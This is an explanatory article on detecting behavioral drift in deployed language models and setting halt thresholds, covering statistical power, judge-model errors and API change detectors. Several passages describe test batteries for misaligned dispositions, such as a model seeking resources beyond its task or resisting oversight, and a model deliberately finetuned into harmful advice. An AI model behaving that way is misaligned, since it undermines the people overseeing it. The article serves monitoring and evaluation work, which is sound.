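# Measuring behavioral drift in deployed language models and setting halt thresholds

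## What drift is and what a tripwire does

Behavioral drift is a change in how a deployed language model tends to respond, measured against a stated baseline. A deployed model is one that people use, directly or through an API. The baseline can be an earlier version of the model, the start of a conversation, or an agent's stored memory from an earlier date. Drift matters because people keep relying on old test results. A firm that checked a model for harmful answers in the spring and still uses it in the autumn assumes that its behavior has stayed about the same, which can be wrong even if nobody at the firm changed anything. One response to this problem is a tripwire, a threshold set in advance together with an action that must follow if it is crossed, such as returning to the previous version.

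### What the deployed system consists of

The deployed system that people call "the model" has several parts. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produced. The system prompt is the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Sampling settings, such as the temperature, control how much randomness goes into choosing each word, and the reasoning setting controls whether, and for how long, the model writes out its working before it answers. Serving software runs the weights on servers, routes requests and filters inputs and outputs. The context is the text available to the model at a given moment, including the conversation so far and any documents or tool results. Memory consists of notes that an agent saves in one session and reads back into its context in a later one.

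A change in any one of these can change behavior even if the others stay the same. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows this for the reasoning setting. Kaplan trained a copy of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. With reasoning on, it gave harmful answers to 2% of about 240 new medical questions. With reasoning off, the same weights gave harmful answers to 42%, a difference far too large to be chance. Changing servers had a smaller effect. Readings of the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances, though some of that may be chance. Kaplan advises against treating differences of that size as drift when comparing readings from different servers.

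Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes three changes to other parts of the assembly that made the company's coding agent worse for some users. None of them changed the weights. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits had made the program look frozen. Users found the agent less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on April 7. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to make idle sessions quicker to resume. Because of a bug, once a session had been idle for over an hour, the software deleted all but the latest block of the model's earlier reasoning on every subsequent turn. This made the agent forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16, the company added a line to the system prompt to make the model less wordy, but it made the model's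 code worse, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

Different hosts can also serve the same weights differently. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that Together AI served the open model gpt-oss-120b at a stated reduced numerical precision, while Groq did not disclose the precision it used. When Microsoft's Azure service hosts OpenAI's models, it applies by default a content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks. A measurement of drift therefore has to record the whole deployed system, or a difference between hosts can look like a change over time.

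### Four things that users call drift

Anthropic's three changes reached different users on different schedules, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline, and at first Anthropic had trouble telling the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. A complaint that a model has got worse could have any of four different causes.

One is a new version released under the same name. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name deepseek-chat in continuous service from May 2024, but Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases of the model behind it in nineteen months.

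A serving fault is a defect in the systems around the model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a March 13 fix for a small bug in the image encoder used with GPT-5.4 and notes that some uses might now see better results. The model name stayed the same. Deliberate serving changes are a related category. In February, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and stated that the weights were unchanged, which leaves open whether any answers changed.

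Context or memory can change a model's behavior even when the provider has altered nothing. As a conversation grows longer or an agent accumulates notes, the model responds to different text. A fresh session with empty memory usually reveals this, because the old behavior returns. However, some serving faults also act through the context. Anthropic's session bug was one, and anyone who tested only fresh sessions would have missed it. The company's own evaluations did not reproduce the problem at first.

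The remaining cause is a change in what users ask. Suppose a system refuses 98% of harmful requests and, by mistake, 1% of ordinary ones. If harmful requests rise from 1% to 2% of traffic, the overall refusal rate climbs from about 2.0% to 2.9%. This is not drift under the definition above, because the system treats each kind of request as before, but an operator who watches only the overall rate cannot distinguish it from drift. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, counts shifts in prompts and in the user population among the reasons to keep monitoring a model after release, since an unchanged model can become less reliable on the requests it now gets.

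Probes help to tell the causes of drift apart. A probe is a fixed question or task that a tester gives repeatedly, and a set of probes is a battery. If the live figures change but the results of a battery run in fresh sessions do not, the likely causes are the users' requests or the context, though a fault that appears only in long sessions is also possible. If the battery results change too, something changed in the weights or around them, and testers cannot tell which from the answers alone.

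*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) ran into this limit. The study had a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decide how much to invest in a startup whose founder varied only in name, gender and university. It sent 5,400 requests in September 2025 and the same 5,400 a year later. Across nine measures of bias taken together, the results differed by an amount that an unchanged model would show only about once in 200 times. No single measure showed a clear change after correction for the number of tests, and a repeat five weeks later detected no further change. This is fair evidence that something changed, but the cause is unknown. Facchini could not tell a change in serving from a silent replacement of the model, and the 2025 run had not logged which model the API reported.

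### Snapshots and names that move

Much of the confusion over new versions comes from names. A snapshot is one fixed release of a model, and its name often includes a date, as in gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time. OpenAI updated its alias chat-latest on June 24 and again on August 6, 2026, and recommends other models for production use. A result obtained through an alias describes the snapshot it pointed to that day. By Kaplan's account, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through an alias, two months apart, and the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed by the second test. The name alone doesn't show whether the provider had changed the model in between. The best-known study of drift at least compared two identified versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023.

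The format of a model's name doesn't reliably show whether requests will keep going to the same model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is a snapshot with fixed weights. Facchini found in Google's changelog that the company has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash since October 8, 2026, even though the requested name includes a version number.

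Pinning, which means calling a snapshot by its exact name, removes only one source of drift. Anthropic warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a fixed model can change and occasionally produce minor differences in behavior. Pinning also doesn't let outsiders verify which system they are using. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine developers they examined with public APIs offered versioned names, and two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering their requests was the one in the published safety evaluation.

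### The parts of a tripwire

A working tripwire has six parts: a quantity to measure, a baseline, a threshold, a time limit for detection, an action, and a person who decides.

The quantity a tripwire measures determines which changes can set it off. Anthropic's line about wordiness had passed several weeks of internal testing without a problem. The company then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop with the wordiness line compared with the prompt without it (Anthropic gives no margin of error). A tripwire on the original set of evaluations would not have gone off at any threshold.

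The baseline needs a full description, including the prompt and settings. Ideally, it should still exist when an alarm goes off, but it may not. Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name and at the same access point a year later, and OpenAI has since scheduled that model's shutdown for January 2027.

Xie gives the standard form for the threshold. The operator turns each interaction into a score, combines the scores into a running figure, and raises an alarm the first time that figure passes a set level. The operator picks the level so that alarms are rare while the system behaves normally. Factories have used control charts on the same principle for a century.

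A threshold without a time limit guarantees little, because a monitor that notices a harmful change after a year still counts as having detected it. Anthropic reversed its three changes after 34, 15 and 4 days. Under a one-week limit, the first two reversals would have come too late.

Possible actions range from a closer look to a full stop. Xie lists recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review and the suspension of a feature. Abraham and Bucknall propose different duties for different triggers. A marked shift in capability or in refusals would require the provider to fully re-evaluate the model, and a drift in its general pattern of answers would require the provider to update the documentation. A changed component, such as a new system prompt or classifier, would require a logged disclosure. This last trigger is easy to apply and hard to dispute because it needs no measurement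 of behavior, but it also goes off for changes that make no difference to anyone.

When a tripwire fires, someone has to decide what to do, and the options depend on who that is. A provider can restore an old version of the model. A customer whose supplier has replaced the model cannot restore the old one, but can switch to another or turn the feature off. Naming the decision-maker in advance settles who may halt a product while others still argue that the alarm is only noise.

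### A one-point fall

A change in a model's test results is sometimes only noise. Suppose a system refused 980 of 1,000 harmful requests (98%) in its baseline test and refuses 970 of 1,000 (97%) today. Even an unchanged system would seldom score exactly 980 twice, because chance affects both the choice of requests and the model's answers. This variation is called sampling noise, and the standard error measures its typical size. For a rate of 98% on 1,000 requests, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points. Both tests are noisy, so if the system hasn't changed, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.6 points. A fall of one point is about one and a half times that, which is a reason to test again but only a weak reason to halt the system.

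A tripwire on this rate can raise a false alarm when the system has not changed, or it can miss a real change. Power is the probability of catching a real change of a given size, so a test with 80% power to detect a one-point fall misses such a fall one time in five. The table shows how three rules perform, assuming that every test draws fresh requests and that each request is an independent trial.

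| Requests in each test | Alarm if the refusal rate falls by at least | False alarms when nothing has changed | Power against a real fall from 98% to 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 point | about 1 test in 15 | about 53% |
| 1,000 | 2 points | about 1 test in 1,000 | about 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | about 6 tests in 1,000 | about 99% |

With 1,000 requests, the operator can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. The two-point rule almost never raises a false alarm, but it misses ten out of eleven real one-point falls. Using 10,000 requests reduces both errors compared with the one-point rule at 1,000, but costs ten times as much.

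Whether 97% is acceptable depends on how harmful the answers are. A fall from 98% to 97% means that the system answers three harmful requests in a hundred instead of two, a 50% increase. On 100,000 such requests a month, that makes 1,000 additional harmful answers. A halt would probably do more harm than good if these answers contain mild insults, but even 98% may have been too low if they contain working instructions for an attack. A change can also be harmless or welcome. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, measures drift as the share of requests whose outcome, such as an answer or a refusal, differs between two versions. It treats these differences as cases to inspect rather than as failures, since an update may have corrected earlier mistakes. The measure does not detect when a correct answer is replaced by a wrong one, because both count as answers.

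Published thresholds seldom come with a justification. Abraham and Bucknall present theirs only as illustrations, and say that calibrating them depends on value judgments about which behaviors matter, which they do not try to resolve. Anyone who sets a tripwire faces those judgments in deciding which measurable quantities track a change that matters, and what could justify halting at one particular level rather than a slightly higher or lower one.

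## How small a change can be told from noise

A halt threshold set below the smallest change its test can detect will mostly be triggered by noise. The one-point fall in refusals was an easy case because it assumed fresh, independent requests and perfect scoring. Real tests of behavior usually repeat the same questions, ask each one in several wordings, and use another AI model to score the answers. All of this affects how much two measurements of an unchanged system can differ.

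### Calibrating a test on an unchanged model

Kaplan's method starts with stems, questions that are each written to reveal one disposition (a stable tendency, such as refusing harmful requests). A separate model rewrites each stem in six wordings, called probes. The self-interest battery uses 180 probes from 30 stems to test whether a model declines resources, access or influence that its task does not need. A second battery of the same size tests whether a model accepts human oversight. A third has 35 harmful requests, each in a single wording.

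Each model configuration answers every probe twice, in independent samples. The open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then sorts the replies into categories, one of which counts as aligned. On self-interest probes, only declining counts as aligned, so hedging does not. Drift is the difference between two configurations' aligned rates, in percentage points.

Kaplan pairs the comparison by subtracting one configuration's score on a probe from the other's score on the same probe. This removes most of the effect of differences in question difficulty. The variance of the difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, so the noise falls if both models tend to score low on the same questions (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance without requiring more questions.

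Kaplan estimates the uncertainty by drawing 30 stems at random from the 30, allowing repeats, and recalculating the drift. Kaplan does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Drawing whole stems keeps the paraphrases of each question together, so six similar answers to one question do not count as six separate pieces of evidence.

The null test compares the two samples from the same configuration. Their true difference is zero even if the classifier is biased, because the bias affects both samples equally. Kaplan ran this test on 40 configurations. On self-interest, the signed differences averaged 0.6 points, but a typical pair of samples differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Someone who ran this battery once in May and once in June on an unchanged model could therefore easily see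 a three-point change. Kaplan's main comparisons pool both samples, which reduces this noise.

A null test can also expose faults in the test itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), which introduced the method, tested a faster way of generating text that in theory leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. Nonzero readings revealed two software defects that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality. But a null test doesn't measure sensitivity, since a classifier that called every reply aligned would pass it. Both of Kaplan's studies therefore also measure changes known to be real.

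Kaplan then divides the noise by source. The classifier gave the same label to 98.5% of 600 replies when it scored them again. Its inconsistency accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons, and the tested models' randomness accounted for 73 to 96%. The rest came from real differences between questions in how much the answers had changed. A more consistent classifier would therefore add little precision, so Kaplan recommends using more questions instead.

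Asking more questions does not remove the differences between servers, which can reach about 3 points. In one comparison, the unmodified Qwen model scored 2.8 points lower on a later server instance than on the first (95% interval 0.3 to 5.6 points lower). However, the classifier has to put every reply into a category, even one that misunderstands the question. Excluding such replies shrank the gap to 0.3 points, with an interval from 3.0 points lower to 2.1 higher, so the servers may have contributed little to the original difference. Kaplan advises running both versions on the same server. API customers cannot choose their server, but they can spread null tests over several days to see how much readings vary.

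### The minimum detectable drift

The minimum detectable drift is the smallest true change that a test would detect with a stated probability, called its power and usually set at 80%. It is calculated from the standard error of the measured drift. A conventional two-sided test at the 5% level flags a change when the measurement is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true drift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, noise would bring the measurement below that threshold half the time, so power would be only 50%. A measurement falls more than 0.84 standard errors short of the true value 20% of the time, so 80% power requires a true drift of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. For 95% power, the true drift must be 3.6 standard errors. The higher power suits a monitor for which missing an unsafe change is the worst error.

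The smallest drift that Kaplan's self-interest battery could detect with 30 stems was about 3 to 11 points. For the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. The table shows one comparison for each of three configurations and scales the results to a target of 5 points.

| Model | Approximate aligned rate, self-interest | Detectable drift, self-interest (30 stems) | Stems needed for 5 points | Detectable drift, harmful requests (35 questions) | Questions needed for 5 points |
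|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 95% | 3.2 points | about 12 | 14.7 points | about 300 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 85% | 6.5 points | about 50 | 23.3 points | about 760 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 10.8 points | about 140 | 19.6 points | about 540 |

Much of the difference on self-interest comes from the starting rate. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is about 0.05 at 95% and 0.23 at 63%, so a model that nearly always gives the same answer is less noisy. But a battery on which the model starts near 100% has almost no room to show an improvement and can compress differences between versions. Kaplan advises writing questions that keep the model away from both ends of the scale.

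The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of stems, so halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many stems. For Llama, lowering it from 10.8 points to 5.4 would take 120 stems, and lowering it to 2.7 would take 480. Detecting the one-point fall in refusals discussed earlier would take about 4,300 harmful requests, even at the noise level of Kaplan's most precise comparison of refusals.

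Asking each question more times also helps, but only up to a point. In Miller's formula, repeated answers reduce the randomness in a model's answers but not the variation between questions. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even unlimited answers would leave it at about 6.6.

Repeating each question helps more when the randomness in a model's answers is larger than the variation between questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same tests and found that this was usually the case. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of two models that each solve about half the problems needs a gap of 11 points for statistical significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging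 over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. A true gap the size of the threshold would be detected only half the time. For it to be detected 80% of the time, it would have to be about 1.4 times as large. Wang's data all come from tests with correct answers, so repetition may help more or less on tests of refusals or self-interest.

### Rare behaviors and related questions

Many reports of drift concern behaviors that occur in less than 1% of replies. Kaplan considers a study that reports a rise in a model's misalignment rate from 0.4% to 0.9%. The number of independent replies needed from each version, at 80% power and the 5% level, is

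n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.004 × 0.996 + 0.009 × 0.991] / (0.009 − 0.004)²

which comes to about 4,000. At that size, the study would expect about 16 misaligned replies from one version and 36 from the other. With 500 replies each, it would expect two from one and four or five from the other, a gap that chance produces easily.

Replies to paraphrases of one question are not independent, so more replies are needed. If each stem yields m replies with a correlation of ρ between them, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. Kaplan's method gives twelve paired results per stem (six wordings, two samples each), so a correlation of only 0.18 triples the variance. This raises the required number of replies from 4,000 to 12,000, or twelve for each of 1,000 stems.

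A factor of three is the highest design effect Kaplan found. Across six self-interest comparisons, the design effect rose with the size of the drift, from 0.9 where no drift was detectable to 3.0 where the drift was 43 points. Stems differ in how strongly they respond to a change, and these differences raise the design effect more when the change is large. Detecting a rise from 0.4% to 0.9% might therefore take fewer than 12,000 replies, but Kaplan did not measure the design effect for behaviors this rare.

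Clustering can have a larger effect than this. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error, a ninefold increase in variance. The extreme case is a study with many replies to very few questions. According to Kaplan, the evaluation that Betley and colleagues used in their work on misalignment had only eight. Repeated answers do not increase the number of independent questions, and Kaplan considers such readings mostly too imprecise to show a change in a single model.

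### What "no change found" rules out

A test can find no change because nothing changed or because it was too weak to detect the change. The equivalence bound is the largest change that could still be present. Kaplan takes the 90% interval for the measured drift and reports the smallest range centered on zero that contains it. For example, an interval from −2.9 to +0.9 points gives a bound of 2.9 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the bound combines two tests, each at the 5% level, one for whether the drift is lower than −2.9 points and one for whether it is higher than +2.9.

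Two of Kaplan's comparisons show why the bound matters. Neither detected drift on self-interest. One found a fall of 1.2 points with a bound of 2.9, which rules out a large change. The other found a fall of 4.7 points with a bound of 9.2, which is compatible with either no change or a fall of nine points. Reporting both results as "no significant drift" would hide this difference.

The smaller bound doesn't account for variation between server instances, and the two versions in that comparison ran on different ones. It also applies only to the configuration tested. With reasoning off, the same comparison showed a fall of 30 points.

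Even a test for any kind of change in a model's outputs can miss some changes. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) collect several answers before and after a change and compute how similar they are in meaning. They then shuffle the "before" and "after" labels many times to see how large a difference arises by chance. They caution that a result within the range of chance means only that their similarity measure found no shift. The answers could still differ in ways that it does not capture.

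An operator should choose the tolerance before seeing the data, because it is easy to find one that a finished result meets. Kaplan's earlier study set its tolerance in advance, at 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale. The drift study used 5 percentage points as a reference but did not fix it in advance. A test also needs enough precision to confirm that an unchanged system is within tolerance. To have an 80% chance of confirming this, the standard error can be at most about a third of the tolerance, or 1.7 points for a tolerance of 5. Thirty stems are enough to achieve this for Qwen with reasoning on, but not for Llama.

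### Whether a judge's errors cancel

A judge is an AI model that scores another model's replies, as Kaplan's classifier does. Judges make mistakes, but Kaplan argues that they can still detect drift. If a judge makes the same errors before and after a change, the errors cancel in the comparison.

A formula from Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, makes it possible to check this. Let the true positive rate (TPR) be the share of bad replies that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) the share of good replies that it flags by mistake. Then

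judged failure rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true failure rate

If both error rates stay the same, subtracting the "before" figure from the "after" figure removes the first term, so the measured change is (TPR − FPR) times the true change. A judge with constant error rates cannot create a change where there is none, and it cannot reverse a real one as long as it flags bad replies more often than good ones. But it makes real changes look smaller. In a check, Kaplan's classifier for medical advice passed every known-safe answer but flagged only 77% of the known-harmful ones. At those rates, a true rise of 10 points would read as 7.7. The minimum detectable drift grows accordingly, so a test that can detect a change of 5 points in the judged rate needs a change of about 6.5 points in the true rate.

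Kaplan's argument therefore holds for the existence and direction of a change, but not for its size. It also requires the same judge, with the same instructions, to score both versions with the same error rates. The null test cannot check whether the error rates are the same, although Kaplan presents it as direct evidence that errors cancel. Two samples from one model contain the same mix of replies, so the judge's error rates on them must match. An updated model may write longer or more cautious replies, which could mislead the judge in new ways.

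Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, documents a case in which the errors did not cancel. Crayton asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, then followed up with different prompts. An automatic scorer flagged unsupported claims with an F1 score (which combines missed and false flags) of 0.92. On 300 matched cases, the scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims when the user expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than when the user simply asked it to reconsider. A second AI rater found a difference of only 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. By that standard, the scorer had overstated the difference by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8), though the second rater could also be wrong. The study shows that a scorer with good overall accuracy can distort a comparison, but because it compared prompts rather than model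 versions, it does not show how often this happens after an update.

An update that makes a model more capable may also change how accurately a judge model scores it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges underrate the accuracy of models stronger than themselves and overrate that of weaker ones, partly because they accept wrong answers that they would have given too. If an update makes a model stronger than its judge, the judge may therefore miss part of the improvement. This evidence concerns factual accuracy, and judging a refusal may well be easier.

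The choice of judge can also matter much more than Kaplan's figure of 2 to 16% suggests. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three AI judges rate the safety of 141 responses. Differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average rating, and their disagreements over particular responses for another 17%. Ordinary standard errors, which ignore such choices, were 53 to 70% too small in Messing's safety and political-ideology examples. Kaplan's figure is lower because it measures how consistently one classifier repeats its own labels, not whether another classifier would agree. Keeping the same judge removes the effect of its general strictness from a comparison over time, but not the effect of any tendency to treat one version more harshly than the other, which Messing's method does not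 yet estimate.

A judge's errors can also hide a change. Suppose that harmful answers rise from 10% to 15% of replies but become subtler, so that the judge catches 51% of them instead of 77%. It flags about 7.7% of replies both times, so the measured drift is almost zero. Asking more questions would not reveal the change, but a second judge might if it misses different kinds of answers. In Kaplan's study, a judge that graded replies from 1 to 7 detected a small shift in one Llama model that the classifier missed, but it missed a change in Qwen's refusals that the classifier detected.

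Correcting for a judge's errors takes a large number of trusted labels. Crayton estimated separate error rates for each prompt from 48 labeled responses and used those rates to correct one comparison. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, too wide to be useful. A better method is to have a more trusted rater score the same sample of cases from both versions and to compare those scores directly.

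### When the judge itself changes

Many judges are commercial models that their providers update. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five such updates to judges that grade essays. All five changed how severely the judge graded, and none met the study's standard for equivalent agreement before and after the update. Agreement changed measurably in four of the five, but not always in the same direction, so there is no standard correction.

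*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as the judge of a fixed set of proposals changed 59% of the top-ranked selection. The new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Such a judge would look excellent in a null test because it would give nearly identical readings for almost any two sets of replies.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell a changed judge from a changed system. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of items, called anchors, and the current judge rescores them at regular intervals. Changes in the monitored system cannot affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge has changed. In Li's experiments, the method identified a switch from one Gemini model to another as a change of judge in all 60 runs. The switch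 moved scores by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from zero to one, about as much as the smaller drifts that Kaplan's self-interest battery can detect.

Anchors show that the judge has changed, but the operator needs the old replies to restore the comparison with the baseline. Kaplan recommends storing every reply so that a new judge can score the old and new replies together, even if the old model and the old judge are no longer available.

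## Detecting that the model behind an API has changed

A customer who uses a model through an API may want to know whether the endpoint, the address that receives the requests, still produces the same distribution of outputs. This distribution is the set of possible replies to each prompt and their probabilities. Comparing two distributions requires no judge, so it avoids the scoring errors described above. The cheapest method costs less than a dollar a year. However, an alarm from such a test doesn't show whether the change matters.

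### Why the texts cannot simply be compared

Deployed models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to its probability, so two long replies to the same prompt will almost always differ even if nothing has changed. This makes the simplest test, sending the same prompt now and next month and checking whether the replies match, unreliable. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) considers a test that counts exact matches and points out that a small sample of replies may contain no duplicates.

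Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, the same prompt can produce different replies. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can alter the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because the hardware rounds its intermediate results, a different order changes the last digits. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this can change which token ranks first when two have nearly equal scores. A user cannot control which other requests share the batch. Other parts of the serving software also affect the output. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

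Information from the provider does not solve the problem either. OpenAI's older API returns a code with each reply, called system_fingerprint, which is meant to identify the configuration that produced it, but an alarm for every new code would go off constantly. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. They received between 37 and 223 different codes per name, even though four of the names were dated snapshots. No code accounted for more than 19% of the replies under any name.

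### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues replaced exact matching with partial similarity. The tester collects about ten replies to each of 25 prompts from the endpoint, and as many from a reference. The reference can be a copy of the published weights or the same endpoint at an earlier date. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token or character. It then calculates

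distance = average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If both samples come from the same distribution, replies resemble those in the other sample as much as those in their own, and the distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is close to zero. Shuffling the replies between the two samples, as Rauba and colleagues do, shows how large the distance can get by chance. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

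At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that ran at reduced numerical precision or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to their text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per test. Eleven differed detectably from the weights Meta had published.

Later results were less favorable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the method's power to detect reduced precision in smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is what a test with a 5% false-alarm rate achieves by chance. The method is also expensive to run continuously, costing about $146 a year for hourly sampling at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

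### Log-probability tracking

Before generating each token, a model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The text contains only the sampled tokens, but some APIs also return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. If an update raises one token's probability from 40% to 44%, detecting the change from sampled text with 80% power would take about 2,400 replies before the update and 2,400 after it. The log probability shows the rise directly, and the only noise is small variations between servers and batches.

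Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a monitor on this idea. It sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. After repeating this for two periods, it computes

S = (1/n) × Σ |ā₁ − ā₂|

Here n is the number of different tokens seen in either period, and ā₁ and ā₂ are a token's average log probabilities in the first and second periods. If a token is missing from a returned list, the monitor substitutes the lowest value on that list. As before, shuffling the responses between the periods gives a p-value.

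Chauvin and colleagues tested sensitivity by making 58 altered copies of each of five small open models. They trained some copies on 1 to 512 extra examples and altered others by removing weights or adding noise. They scored each detection method by its AUC, the probability that it scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915 (95% interval 0.864 to 0.958), against 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) for Model Equality Testing. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but all the methods had trouble with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

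A third detector, accuracy on 100 algebra questions, reached 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944), so the advantage over a conventional benchmark may be small. But hourly sampling for a year would cost $332 with the algebra questions and $0.14 with log probabilities. The $0.14 covers one request an hour, so collecting the ten responses that the benchmark used for each side of a comparison takes ten hours.

### 189 endpoints checked every hour

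Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months, though not every endpoint for the whole period. Each hour, the monitor calculated S by comparing the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. The researchers had no record of real changes against which to tune an alarm, so they set it to go off only when S was both above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean, taken over 100 values.

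The condition based on standard deviations was meant to prevent false alarms on endpoints that always fluctuate a lot, and the fixed floor was meant to filter out small shifts. This explains why the rule has two parts, but not why the numbers are 12 and 1.0, or whether a threshold in standard deviations can be justified at all. The floor made the field monitor much less sensitive than the laboratory test. An S of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the listed tokens have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the rise from 40% to 44% would fall far below it. The monitor also compared adjacent days, so it could miss a change that a provider introduced gradually over several weeks.

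The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the weights are public. The rule flagged none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints, which rules out only large, sudden changes in the response to "x".

No provider confirmed a change. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. It is therefore unknown how many of the 37 alarms reflected real changes, or how many changes the monitor missed.

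The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when called through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests by that route.

### Prompts on which the model is undecided

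*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the output text. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token of the reply.

The reason these prompts are so sensitive lies in how temperature works. If two tokens have scores z₁ and z₂, the odds of choosing the first over the second at temperature T are

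odds = exp((z₁ − z₂) / T)

When two tokens have equal scores, the model chooses each half the time at any temperature. If an update raises the first token's score, z₁, by 0.05, that token's share at a temperature of 1 rises from 50% to 51.2%, and detecting the change would take about 25,000 replies from before the update and as many from after. At a temperature of 0.01, the share rises to 99.3%, which a handful of replies can reveal. If one token had already been well ahead, the model would have chosen it nearly every time both before and after the update, and the replies would not have revealed the change.

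Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and variation between batches make near-ties behave like ties. The noise that prevents exact comparison therefore helps B3IT find its prompts. The tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. For up to five of these prompts, the tester then collects 50 replies as a baseline. Each later check takes three replies per prompt and measures how far the token frequencies have moved from the baseline, on a scale from 0 to 1.

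One border input would not be enough, because even if the model hasn't changed, three replies to an evenly split prompt will all be the same one time in four, which looks just like a collapse to a single token. The chance of this happening on five independent prompts at once is about 1 in 1,000.

On an extended version of the same benchmark, with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, run at temperature zero, reached 0.61 for the same cost and 0.88 for $67. Chauvin and colleagues surveyed 131 commercial endpoints and found border inputs on 73% to 78% of them, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they paid for extra reasoning tokens. B3IT fails when a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the tester cannot see the first token.

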